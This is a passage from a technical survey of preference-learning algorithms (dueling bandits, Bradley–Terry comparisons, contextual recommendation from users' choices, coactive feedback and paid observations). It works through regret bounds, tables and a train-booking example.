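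The assistant can still learn the exchange rates between features from comparisons. With weights of 0.3 per hour saved and −0.01 per euro, an hour is worth 30 euros at any noise level, which is enough to choose a train. The missing scale matters when the assistant must weigh the traveller's preferences against something outside the comparisons, such as another traveller's wishes or the nuisance of answering a question.

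### Choosing the pair

An assistant can't treat "the first option wins" as a reward and run an ordinary bandit algorithm. Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, points out that the algorithm would end up showing the best option next to the worst, because that pair produces the most wins. Saha's algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, begins with random pairs until the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix $V$ reaches one. Each later round has four steps.

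1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood. The estimate $\hat\theta$ makes the predicted answers match the observed ones along every feature: $\sum_s\big(o_s-\sigma((x_s-x_s')^\top\hat\theta)\big)(x_s-x_s')=0$, where $o_s$ is 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise.
2. Keep every option that may still be the best. An option $x$ stays if $(x-y)^\top\hat\theta+\eta\,\|x-y\|_{V^{-1}}>0$ for every other option $y$, where $\eta$ sets the width of the error margin.
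3. Among the remaining options, show the pair with the largest $\|x-x'\|_{V^{-1}}$, which is the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain.
4. Record the answer and add the new difference to $V$.

Suppose any of the three trains in the earlier example (the fast train, its near-twin and the slow, comfortable train) could still be the best. The assistant would ask the person to choose between the fast train and the comfortable one. Asking about the fast train and its near-twin would reveal little, because the two are so similar that the answer would be almost random under any plausible weights.

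If the error margins are valid, the best option always remains after the second step. Any other remaining option is worse than the best by at most $2\eta$ times the uncertainty of their difference. The algorithm shows the pair of remaining options whose difference is most uncertain, so the uncertainty of that pair limits the loss in each round. The rest of the proof follows the one for the optimistic algorithm with ratings.

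Saha also gives a staged algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ on short menus, up to logarithmic factors, and proves that no method can improve on that rate. Maximum-Informative-Pair's guarantee is weaker, with $d$ in place of $\sqrt d$, but it often did better in Saha's simulations. Showing more than two options at once doesn't improve the worst-case rate if choices are noisy and the assistant learns only the winner.

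GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, replaces the separate elimination step with a single calculation. It picks both options together by maximising

$$\hat u_t(x)+\hat u_t(x')+\omega_t(x,x'),$$

where $\hat u_t$ is the estimated utility and $\omega_t$ is the widest disagreement about the difference between $x$ and $x'$ among all utilities that still fit the data. The disagreement is zero when the two options are the same, so an identical pair gets no bonus.

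The two rules can select different options when one candidate is risky. Suppose the assistant estimates the value of the fast train at 0.5, the comfortable train at 0.4 and a night bus at −0.3. The plausible differences from the fast train span 1.2 for the comfortable train and 1.7 for the bus, which is just wide enough that the bus could be the best option. Saha's rule selects the bus to compare with the fast train because the bus is more uncertain. GINOP selects the comfortable train, which scores 2.1 against the bus's 1.9, because its score also includes the options' estimated values.

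Checking every pair takes time when there are many options. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) therefore takes the option that looks best and searches only for a second option to pair with it, using optimistic estimates. For twenty trains, that means checking 19 pairs instead of 190.

### Comparisons against ratings

A learner can't do much better with comparisons than with ratings, because it can use ratings to imitate a comparison algorithm. Saha's proof of the lower bound uses this idea. Whenever the comparison algorithm asks for a pair, the imitator takes both options in successive rounds and reports which one received the higher rating. If the noise in each rating follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the difference between two such noises follows the logistic curve, and the reports fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. So in the worst case, the regret (the value lost by not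 always choosing the best option) from $T$ comparisons is at least half the regret from $2T$ ratings.

The imitator discards the size of the difference between the two ratings. When the options are nearly equal, this loses only half the information about which is better and by how much, but the loss is much greater when one option is far better.

The information in one answer is proportional to the slope of the logistic curve, $\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. The slope is 0.25 for equally good options but only 0.000045 for options that differ by 10. A traveller who prefers a direct train to a night coach by 10 will pick the coach about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the difference were 8, the traveller would pick the coach about once in 3,000 comparisons, so in either case the assistant would probably see the traveller choose only the train for years.

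The constant $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope on the range in use. If utilities lie between $-S$ and $S$, differences go up to $2S$, and

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\sigma'(2S)}=2+e^{2S}+e^{-2S}.$$

For $S=5$, $\kappa$ is more than 22,000. (Saha uses $\kappa$ for the smallest slope itself, which is the reciprocal of the $\kappa$ used here.) In the running example, good and bad options differ by about 1, and $\kappa$ is about 5 if one unit of utility equals one unit of choice noise. If the traveller's choices were a tenth as noisy, the same difference would be 10 units of noise and $\kappa$ would again exceed 22,000.

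Earlier bounds for linear utility, including Saha's, are of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$. This would mean that a decisive traveller is thousands of times harder to learn from than an undecided one, which is implausible. The bounds are too large because their analysis treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as possible. For ten features, 10,000 decisions and a weight vector no longer than one, Saha's formula gives a regret of more than 450,000, although the true regret can't exceed 20,000.

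A good algorithm soon stops asking about pairs in which one option is much better than the other. The difference in utility between two options is never larger than their combined loss relative to the best option. If both are nearly the best, they are also nearly equal, so the slope is close to 0.25 and the answer is informative. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, stress that *both* options have to be good for this to work. An assistant that shows the best train next to a terrible coach has no weak regret, but it learns almost nothing from the answer.

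Researchers first used the local slope to remove $\kappa$ from the leading term of the regret bound for logistic bandits, in which the learner takes one option and gets a yes-or-no response. Louis Faury and colleagues obtained regret of order $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^2$ in 2020. Qiwei Di and colleagues removed $\kappa$ from the leading term for linear dueling bandits in 2025. Zhang and colleagues then extended the idea to general utility functions, and their bound for linear utilities is of order $d\sqrt{ST}+d^2S^2\kappa^2$.

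In September 2026, Ben Yahmed and colleagues proved that GINOP's regret for linear utility is of order

$$d\sqrt{\frac{T}{\sigma'(0)}}+\kappa d^3=2d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3 ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The leading term has the same rate as the best bounds for direct ratings, and it matches a known lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$. They conclude that comparisons are as efficient as ratings in this statistical sense. The claim is about the rate of regret over a long horizon. It doesn't mean that one answer contains as much information as one rating.

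The remaining term, $\kappa d^3$, covers the period when the assistant's estimates are so poor that it may still show lopsided pairs. The table gives both bounds for ten features and $S=5$, omitting their constants and logarithms.

| Decisions | Earlier bounds, $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | GINOP, leading term | GINOP, remaining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 million | 2,000 | 22 million |
| 1 million | 220 million | 20,000 | 22 million |
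| 100 million | 2.2 billion | 200,000 | 22 million |

At 10,000 decisions, the new guarantee is no better than the old one, because $d\sqrt T$ and $d^3$ are both 1,000. With $\kappa=5$, the remaining term is 5,000, and the leading term exceeds it only after about 62,500 decisions, or 17 years at ten a day. The guarantees are upper limits, so actual learning may be much faster. In a simulation with ten features, 30 options and only 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than Saha's algorithm and two others.

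### Do people answer this way?

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will contradict themselves mainly when the options are close. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) tested this with pairs of budgets. In one test, 40 of 84 participants answered consistently with the assumption that moving a budget straight towards their ideal always improves it. Excusing errors when the two options were within 20 per cent of each other raised the number only to 50. In a second test, which held one budget item fixed and moved the others, the number rose from 66 to 69 of 87. Small errors in judging utility therefore explain few of the inconsistencies. The rest could come from mistakes on clear questions or from preferences that don't have the assumed shape.

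The model also requires *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that related models that put all the noise into the utilities have the same requirement, and finds that language models' choices violate it.

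Human data can violate it too. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) re-examined an experiment by John Clithero in which people chose between snacks. From the first two rows of the table, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that people choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks 88 per cent of the time, but they chose it only 61 per cent of the time. The last column gives the best Bradley–Terry fit with every pair weighted equally.

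| Pair | Chose the first | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat or M&M's | 84% | 73.5% |
| M&M's or Fruit Snacks | 58% | 47.5% |
| KitKat or Fruit Snacks | 61% | 71.5% |

The fit puts Fruit Snacks slightly ahead of M&M's, although most people chose M&M's. If the experimenter had never asked about the third pair, the fit would have put M&M's ahead. Pukdee and colleagues proved more generally that when answers don't follow the model, fitting it gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities that are closest on average over the pairs in the data. An assistant that chooses its own questions therefore influences which wrong answer it converges to. More data doesn't remove the error. In one of their simulations, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 when the answers did follow the model.

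Si considers two explanations for the snack data. One is that some pairs are harder to compare than others, so the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on

$$\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{c(x,y)},$$

where $c$ is the difficulty of the comparison. The other is that different people want different things. A population in which 58 per cent rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 39 per cent rank Fruit Snacks first, and 3 per cent rank KitKat first and M&M's last can produce all three percentages, even if nobody ever makes an inconsistent choice.

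Differences between people explained the snack data better than difficulty did, and the same was true of a second experiment, on judging how similar images are. This is encouraging for an assistant with one principal, since some of the evidence against the model comes from pooling many people's answers, but it is a problem for a system that fits a single utility to a household or a crowd of annotators. Such a system can't always separate the different types of people afterwards. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues showed that pairwise answers alone can't identify the mix of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more options.

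Si's result doesn't rule out varying difficulty in other settings. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time and B beats C 90 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 60 per cent of the time. No mixture of people who satisfy the standard model can produce this pattern, but one person who finds A and C hard to compare can. A traveller, for example, may find it easy to compare two morning flights but hard to compare a flight with a night train. If the flight is better by 2 but the comparison is ten times as hard as usual, the traveller chooses the flight only 55 per cent of the time. An assistant using the Bradley–Terry model would infer a difference of 0.2 and conclude that a wrong booking hardly matters.

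Rules for choosing informative pairs may make this worse, because they favour options that differ in poorly tested directions, and people may find those options hardest to compare. A designer could check for this by repeating a few questions and seeing whether the answers vary more than the estimated utilities predict.

### Preferences that no utility fits

If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of utilities can represent those preferences, and there may be no single best option. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a model that allows such cycles. The chance of preferring $x$ to $x'$ is $\mu(x^\top\Theta x')$, where $\mu$ is a curve such as the logistic one and $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed, so that the probabilities of the two possible answers add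 up to one. With $d$ features, $\Theta$ has up to $d(d-1)/2$ separate unknowns. For ten features that is 45, compared with 10 for a linear utility.

The learner then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, which here is a lottery over options that no alternative beats more than half the time. For a symmetric cycle of three trips, this lottery picks each trip a third of the time. Lee and colleagues add a regularisation term, which penalises some lotteries, for example those far from a trusted starting policy. If the options cover every feature direction well enough, a greedy method that plays the equilibrium of its current estimate has regret of order $d^4(\log T)^2$ for a fixed strength of regularisation. A second bound, of order $d^2\sqrt T$, doesn't depend on that strength. Both bounds grow when the options cover the features poorly.

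*Efficient and optimal algorithms for contextual dueling bandits under realizability*, by Krishnamurthy and Saha, achieves the optimal rate for a list of $K$ options under an even more general model. The model replaces utility with a table of the probabilities that one option beats another, and the learner knows only a class of functions that contains the true table. The paper uses *best-response regret*, which compares the learner's choices with the strongest rival to them. In both papers, the loss is a shortfall in the chance of winning a comparison, so it no longer measures how much losing that comparison matters to the principal.

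## Learning from the options people choose for themselves

To learn from comparisons, an assistant has to pick a pair of options and ask about it. Sometimes it can learn more by watching what the person chooses. A map service that suggests a route can see which route the driver actually takes, and that choice is evidence that the driver prefers it to the other routes. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and calls the problem *contextual recommendation*. Others call it *online inverse linear optimization* because the learner infers the objective from an optimal choice.

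1. The assistant sees the menu and recommends an option $\hat x_t$.
2. The principal takes $x_t$, the option with the highest utility on the whole menu.
3. The assistant sees $x_t$, but gets no rating of either option.

Regret is the sum of the differences $\theta^\top(x_t-\hat x_t)$, none of which the assistant observes. It measures the utility the traveller would lose by always following the assistant's advice. A traveller who overrules a bad recommendation avoids that loss.

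### Why the assistant can stop probing

The traveller's choice doesn't depend on the recommendation, so the assistant learns nothing extra by making an odd one and may as well recommend whatever looks best.

When that recommendation is right, it costs nothing. When it is wrong, let $c_t=x_t-\hat x_t$ be the *correction*. The traveller's option is truly at least as good, so $\theta^\top c_t\ge0$. The assistant thought its own option was at least as good, so $\hat\theta_t^\top c_t\le0$. Hence

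$$\text{loss in round } t\;=\;\theta^\top c_t\;\le\;(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top c_t .$$

The loss can't exceed the assistant's error in the direction of the correction, which is the direction the assistant has just learned about. It may be badly wrong in other directions, but those errors didn't add to the loss on this menu.

A greedy assistant that learns from ratings can keep underrating the comfortable train forever, but here the traveller chooses which train to take, and takes the comfortable one on the first morning.

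Round menus force a regret of order $d\sqrt T$ when the feedback is ratings, but they become trivial when the AI sees the option the person chooses. The best point on a ball lies in the direction of the person's weights, so a single choice reveals that direction completely. Oki and Sakaue (2026) note in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that the difficult menus are those without curvature, such as lists of separate options, where many different weights lead to the same choice.

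### A simple algorithm, round by round

CoRectron, which Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, introduced, adapts the perceptron, a classic method for sorting items into two classes that changes its weights only after a mistake. It keeps a matrix of past corrections and computes its estimate from their sum:

$$A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}c_sc_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_{t+1}=A_t^{-1}\sum_{s\le t}c_s .$$

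This is the ridge regression formula again, as if every correction were an option that the traveller had rated 1. The number 1 is arbitrary, since using 2 instead would double all the estimated weights and change no recommendation. The algorithm has no uncertainty bonus and makes no random draws.

Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for speed and 0.8 for comfort, and $\lambda=1$. The assistant initially estimates both weights as zero, so on the first morning it arbitrarily recommends the fast train.

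| Round | Menu (speed, comfort) | Estimate before the round | Recommended | Taken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) or (0, 0.5) | (−0.33, 0.33) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The first correction is $(-1,1)$, which gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\theta_2=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.33\\0.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

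The traveller gave up speed for comfort, and the assistant wrongly concludes that speed is undesirable. The second menu exposes this mistake, because its two trains differ only in speed. The new correction is $(1,0)$, and the estimate becomes $(0.2,0.6)$. In round three the assistant gets the first menu right and does not change its estimate.

The assistant still overrates comfort, treating it as worth 3 times as much as speed when the true ratio is 1.6. This error changes its recommendation only if one train offers between 1.6 and 3 units of speed for each unit of comfort given up. With trains at (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.6), for example, the assistant recommends the second and the traveller takes the first, but the loss is only 0.05.

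The proof that regret grows no faster than $d\log T$ takes four steps.

1. Let $S$ be the sum of all corrections. Each loss is $\theta^\top c_t$, so $R_T=\theta^\top S$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $R_T\le\|\theta\|_{A_T}\|S\|_{A_T^{-1}}$.
2. Since $\hat\theta_t^\top c_t\le0$, a new correction never reinforces the sum of the old ones when $A_{t-1}^{-1}$ measures the overlap. This keeps $\|S\|^2_{A_T^{-1}}$ below $H=\ln(\det A_T/\det\lambda I)$, which is of order $d\log T$ by the elliptical potential lemma.
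3. The other factor satisfies $\|\theta\|_{A_T}^2=\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\sum_t(\theta^\top c_t)^2$, and the last sum consists of squared losses. If no single loss exceeds $B$, that sum is at most $BR_T$.
4. Therefore $R_T^2\le(\lambda\|\theta\|^2+BR_T)H$, which implies

$$R_T\;\le\;BH+\|\theta\|\sqrt{\lambda H}.$$

Regret appears on both sides of the inequality in step 4, so if the assistant has lost little so far, the bound on its total loss is tighter. This is why the result is logarithmic in $T$. With ten features, option and weight vectors of length at most one, and $\lambda=10$, total regret after 10,000 decisions is guaranteed to be at most about 144.

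### Regret that stops growing

Andreas Bärmann, Sebastian Pokutta and Oskar Schneider introduced the online problem in 2017 and proved a bound of order $\sqrt T$. Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the bound to $d\log T$ in 2021. Their method keeps the set of all weights that fit the corrections so far, thickens it by $1/T$ on every side, and uses the thickened set's centre of gravity as its estimate. Each correction cuts through that centre. If the set is still wide in the direction of the cut, the correction removes at least a tenth of its volume. The thickened set is never smaller than a ball of radius $1/T$, so such large cuts can happen only about $d\log T$ times.

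They also found a bound that doesn't depend on $T$, but it grows exponentially with the number of features. Whether a reasonable bound of this kind existed remained open until 2026.

The lower bound shows why regret might stop growing. Suppose each weight is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with equal probability. On day $i$ the menu has two options, which have feature $i$ set to 1 and −1 and all other features set to zero. Earlier choices give no information about feature $i$, so any assistant is wrong half the time, and each mistake loses $2/\sqrt d$. After $d$ days the expected regret is $\sqrt d$, but by then the assistant has seen the sign of every weight and has nothing left to learn. With noisy ratings, however, some weights are too small to detect even after $T$ rounds.

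*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave a fast method whose regret never exceeds about $21d$, however long the horizon. Like CoRectron, the method keeps a matrix $H_t$ that records past corrections, and takes shorter steps in directions it has already tested. Earlier proofs measured progress by the logarithm of the determinant of such a matrix, which can grow without bound. The new proof uses the trace of $H_t^{-1/2}$, which starts at $d$ and can't fall below zero, so it limits the total movement of the estimate. Cogentic, a mathematical discovery system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the main proof from an initial prompt with no further human help.

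Later that month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) gave a method with a regret bound of the optimal order, $\sqrt d$. The constant in that bound is $2^{21}$, about two million, and nobody has proved that the method runs in polynomial time. In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) solved both problems with a deterministic, polynomial-time method whose regret stays below $13\sqrt d$.

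The method by Gupta and colleagues changes how long the assistant remembers that it has tested a direction. In the version by Cai and colleagues, every correction permanently shortens later steps in its direction, so each correction can have only a small effect. Gupta and colleagues cancel this shortening once the estimate has moved far enough from where the correction occurred, which lets each correction have a larger effect at first. One variant of their method needs about $d^2\log T$ arithmetic operations per round on average.

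The table compares these results with those for learning from ratings, for ten features and 10,000 decisions. Every row is for options and weights of length at most one.

| Feedback and method | Rate | Value of the rate | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy ratings, optimistic algorithm | $d\sqrt T$ | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Choices, Sakaue's CoRectron | $d\log T$ | 92 | 144 |
| Choices, Cai and colleagues | $d$ | 10 | 208 |
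| Choices, Sakaue's matrix weights | $\sqrt d$ | 3 | 6.6 million |
| Choices, Gupta and colleagues | $\sqrt d$ | 3 | 40 |

A better rate doesn't always mean a better guarantee over a realistic number of decisions. CoRectron's limit stays below that of Cai and colleagues until about 180,000 decisions, or 50 years at ten a day. But choices do beat ratings. Even the lower bound for ratings on a ball-shaped menu is about 50 at 10,000 decisions and about 500 at a million, while the limit for choices is 40 at both.

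Much of this advantage comes from assuming that the principal never makes a mistake. If ratings had no noise either, rating ten suitably different options once each would determine all ten weights exactly, and the regret would be at most about 20. Regardless of noise, feedback from choices still has the advantage that the assistant never has to give the traveller a bad train to find out how much comfort matters.

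An assistant with finite total regret can still keep making mistakes forever if the losses shrink quickly enough. But if the best option is always better than the others by at least 0.1, every mistake loses at least 0.1, so a total regret of 40 allows no more than about 400 mistakes. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) analyses methods designed for menus with this kind of margin.

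### People who choose badly

Travellers misread timetables, choose in a hurry, and sometimes don't yet know what they want. Let $D$ be the total utility the traveller gives up by choosing options that aren't the best. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, proved that the assistant's recommendations can fall short of the traveller's own choices by at most an amount of order

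$$\sqrt d+d^{1/4}\sqrt D ,$$

whatever pattern the mistakes follow and without the assistant knowing $D$. CoRectron also tolerates such mistakes without modification, with a larger bound of order $d\log T+\sqrt{D\,d\log T}$.

Suppose the traveller gives up 0.01 per decision on average. After 10,000 decisions, $D$ is 100 and the newer bound, leaving out its constant, is about 21. After a million decisions, the bound is about 180. If the traveller keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, the bound therefore grows on the order of $\sqrt T$ again and no longer keeps the regret below a fixed limit.

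These figures compare the assistant with the traveller. To compare it with the best option on each menu, we must add $D$ itself, which grows in proportion to the horizon. The theorem guarantees that the assistant will eventually recommend about as well as the traveller chooses, but it doesn't guarantee anything better. If the traveller habitually takes the first train on the list, the assistant may learn to recommend trains that are as far from the best as the traveller's own choices.

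A different measure is needed when a few choices are completely wrong, for example because a colleague booked some trips on the traveller's account. Oki and Sakaue let $C$ be the number of such rounds and prove a bound of order $(C+1)\,d\log d$ for *M-convex* menus, on which the principal can move between options by exchanging one unit of something for another. A simple example is the menu of all ways to choose three of ten day trips.

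A single choice from such a menu reveals many rankings. If the traveller picks the museum, the castle and the lake, each of these must be worth at least as much as each of the seven trips left out. The assistant draws an arrow from every chosen trip to every rejected one and recommends trips in an order that agrees with the arrows. When the choices are correct and no two trips are equally good, every wrong recommendation adds at least one new arrow. Ten trips have only 45 pairs, so the assistant can be wrong at most 45 times. A more careful algorithm reduces the regret to order $d\log d$.

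The arrows also help the assistant detect corrupted choices. If they lead from the museum to the castle, from the castle to the lake and from the lake back to the museum, at least one choice can't reflect the traveller's fixed preferences. The assistant then discards its arrows and starts again. It doesn't need to know $C$ in advance, but each restart discards what it learned from the uncorrupted choices.

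### Corrections that only improve

A traveller who edits a proposed itinerary may move the departure by an hour without searching for the best possible itinerary. Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims studied learning from such improvements in 2012 and called it *coactive learning*. The principal returns an option that is at least as good as the recommendation, but not necessarily the best.

The argument about corrections still works, because it requires only $\theta^\top c_t\ge0$. Cai and colleagues point out that their bound therefore holds without changing the algorithm, and the same is true of Gupta and colleagues' method. But regret is now the shortfall from the option the person chose. If the assistant proposes an itinerary worth 0.3, the traveller improves it to 0.4, and the best one is worth 0.9, the regret for that round is 0.1 rather than 0.6.

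With ten features, all the traveller's improvements therefore add up to at most about 40. After enough edits, the assistant's proposals will leave little that the traveller would bother to change, though they could still be far from the best. If every edit recovers at least a sixth of the gap to the best itinerary, as in this example, the total shortfall against the best is at most six times as large, or about 240. Without a minimum like this, the total shortfall has no limit, because a traveller who makes only tiny edits can have a tiny regret by this measure and still end up with poor itineraries.

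### People who look only at what they are shown

People rarely look at every option. Gollapudi and colleagues also study a person who reads a short list from the assistant and then chooses something at least as good as the best option on it. If the list has only one entry, the person can take it, and the assistant learns nothing.

With two or more entries on the list, the assistant can learn again, but it has to go back to probing. The algorithm shows the option that looks best together with some chosen at random. If the menu has $K$ options and the assistant shows $h$ of them, the best one is among the random additions with probability $(h-1)/K$, so useful corrections arrive less often and the regret bound grows by a factor of $K/(h-1)$. Multiplying the limit of 40 by this factor gives about 800 for a menu of twenty trains with two on the list, and 200 with five on the list. The random trains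 don't add to regret, which is measured on the main recommendation, but the traveller has to read about them.

The problem can be much worse on very large menus. Gollapudi and colleagues construct a menu with one familiar option worth 0.2 and a huge number of unfamiliar ones. One unfamiliar option is worth 0.8, and the rest are worth almost nothing. The person takes the familiar option unless the 0.8 option is on the list. Each time the person takes the familiar option, the assistant learns only that the 0.8 option wasn't on that list, so it has nothing else to guide its search.

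The number of unfamiliar options in this construction grows exponentially with the number of features. So does the regret, even if the assistant is allowed to show exponentially long lists. A menu of twenty trains is far too small for this construction to apply, but a booking site with tens of thousands of hotels comes closer, especially if the traveller always goes back to the same decent chain when nothing on the first page stands out.

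### People who accept the default

A person who accepts whatever the assistant recommends never corrects it, so the algorithm gets the same feedback as it would if its recommendations were right. Suppose a traveller changes a booking only if another train is better by more than 0.4, because changing it is a nuisance. If the assistant recommends the fast train, worth 0.5, the traveller won't switch to the comfortable one, worth 0.8. CoRectron never updates its estimate, and the traveller loses 0.3 each morning, or 3,000 over 10,000 mornings. The guarantee for coactive feedback still holds, but it doesn't limit this loss, because it covers only the assistant's regret against what the traveller did, which is zero.

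CoRectron at least ignores acceptances. An assistant that treated each acceptance as proof that the recommended train was best would conclude that this traveller values speed more than comfort, and would rule out the true weights.

When people check the alternatives matters a great deal. If the traveller looks through the full menu on a random tenth of mornings and accepts the recommendation on the others, corrections arrive a tenth as often, and the expected regret is at most ten times as large, or about 400 instead of 40. If the traveller looks only when a recommendation seems clearly wrong, smaller mistakes can continue forever. People who trust an assistant have less reason to check it, so feedback may become scarce just as the recommendations begin to determine what they do.

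A designer can restore some of the missing feedback by hiding the recommendation on a random 5 per cent of mornings and letting the traveller choose from the full list. If the traveller picks the best train on those mornings, the expected regret is at most 40/0.05, or 800, over any horizon, even if small mistakes go uncorrected on the other mornings. This is also a form of probing, but the traveller spends a few minutes reading the list instead of taking a worse train.

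## When asking is a separate act with a price

Reading a full list of trains or answering a question takes the traveller a few minutes. But an assistant often gets no feedback if it doesn't interrupt, because the traveller boards the recommended train and says nothing. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) point out in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* that users may give ratings only when prompted, and that frequent prompts can be intrusive.

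Let $c$ be the price of one question, in units of utility. In the running example, a good option is worth about 1 more than a bad one, so if $c = 0.1$, ten questions bother the traveller about as much as one bad booking. Regret now includes the price of every question.

### How many questions to buy

Suppose the assistant can ask for a rating of any option, real or imagined, and learns nothing from its bookings. It asks $m$ questions before the first decision and divides them evenly among the features. On a round menu, with weights of length one and rating noise of variance one, its later mistakes lose about $d^2/(2m)$ per round, just as they did under explore-then-commit. So

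$$R_T\approx cm+\frac{Td^2}{2m},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad m=d\sqrt{\frac{T}{2c}},\quad\text{where}\quad R_T\approx d\sqrt{2cT}.$$

On a fixed list of options, the loss per round can be as large as the standard error $\sqrt{d/m}$, which gives

$$R_T\approx cm+T\sqrt{\frac dm},\qquad\text{smallest at}\quad m=\Big(\frac{T\sqrt d}{2c}\Big)^{2/3},\quad\text{where}\quad R_T\approx 1.9\,(cd)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

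The table applies both formulas to ten features and 10,000 decisions.

| Price of a question | Questions, ball | Regret, ball | Questions, list | Regret, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,071 | 141 | 13,570 | 407 |
| 0.1 | 2,236 | 447 | 2,924 | 877 |
| 1 | 707 | 1,414 | 630 | 1,890 |
| 10 | 224 | 4,472 | 136 | 4,072 |

At a price of 1, the figures match those for explore-then-commit, where a probe also lost about 1. Lowering the price reduces regret less than proportionally, because the assistant asks more questions. At a price of 0.1 on the round menu, it asks one question for every four or five decisions. Few travellers would tolerate that many questions, so a constant price probably understates the burden of the later ones.

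Some assistants can ask only about trips the traveller has actually taken. The question then costs $c$ on top of whatever the trip itself loses, and this changes which trips are worth taking as probes. On a round menu, the small steps that work best with free ratings now yield little information for the full price of a question. With that price added to the trip's own loss, each unit of sideways information at an angle $\delta$ from the best option costs

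$$\frac{c+1-\cos\delta}{\sin^2\delta}.$$

At a price of 0.1, this is lowest at an angle of about 50 degrees. When ratings have a price, an assistant should therefore make few probes, each at a large angle.

### Why close contenders become expensive

When ratings are free, adaptive methods avoid the $T^{2/3}$ rate on a list of options by concentrating their tests on the close contenders. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) explains why this stops working when each rating costs $c$. Telling apart two options that differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ ratings. If ratings are free, each test of the worse option loses only $\Delta$, so the total loss is about $1/\Delta$. If each rating costs $c$, the total cost of the ratings is about $c/\Delta^2$, because $c$ stays the same however similar the options are.

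An assistant that doesn't pay may choose wrongly and lose $T\Delta$. For the hardest principal the two losses are equal, so

$$\frac{c}{\Delta^2}=T\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\Big(\frac cT\Big)^{1/3},\qquad \text{loss}=c^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

This principal's two favourite options differ in value by 0.02. With a price of 0.1 per question and 10,000 decisions to make, finding the better option takes about 2,150 questions, at a total price of 215. Ignoring the difference loses about as much.

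*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proved a lower bound of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and matched it with a method that doesn't adapt to the answers. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (Seldin and colleagues, 2014) had found the same dependence on $T$ for a learner that may buy ratings of several options in one round, including options it didn't choose. Its bound for $N$ options is of order $(cN\ln N)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and holds even when utilities change arbitrarily over time.

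*Partial monitoring* is a general theory of problems like these, in which an action's utility can differ from what the action reveals. In the linear version, each action has a vector that determines its utility and a separate matrix that determines what the learner observes. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) shows that every such problem with finitely many actions belongs to one of four classes.

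| Class | What the feedback allows | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever the weights are | 0 |
| Easy | The learner can compare the contenders using actions that lose little themselves | $\sqrt T$ |
| Hard | The learner can compare the contenders, but only through actions that may lose a fixed amount each time | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Hopeless | No combination of actions separates some of the contenders | $T$ |

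An assistant can easily learn from ordinary ratings, and from comparisons when there is no penalty for asking. Learning is hard when each question carries a penalty, because asking is then never the best action in itself. In the old example of "apple tasting", a seller can't sell an apple after tasting it, but can't find out which apples are rotten without tasting any. Learning is hopeless when the assistant needs to know whether the traveller would rather stay at home but may only ask for comparisons between hotels.

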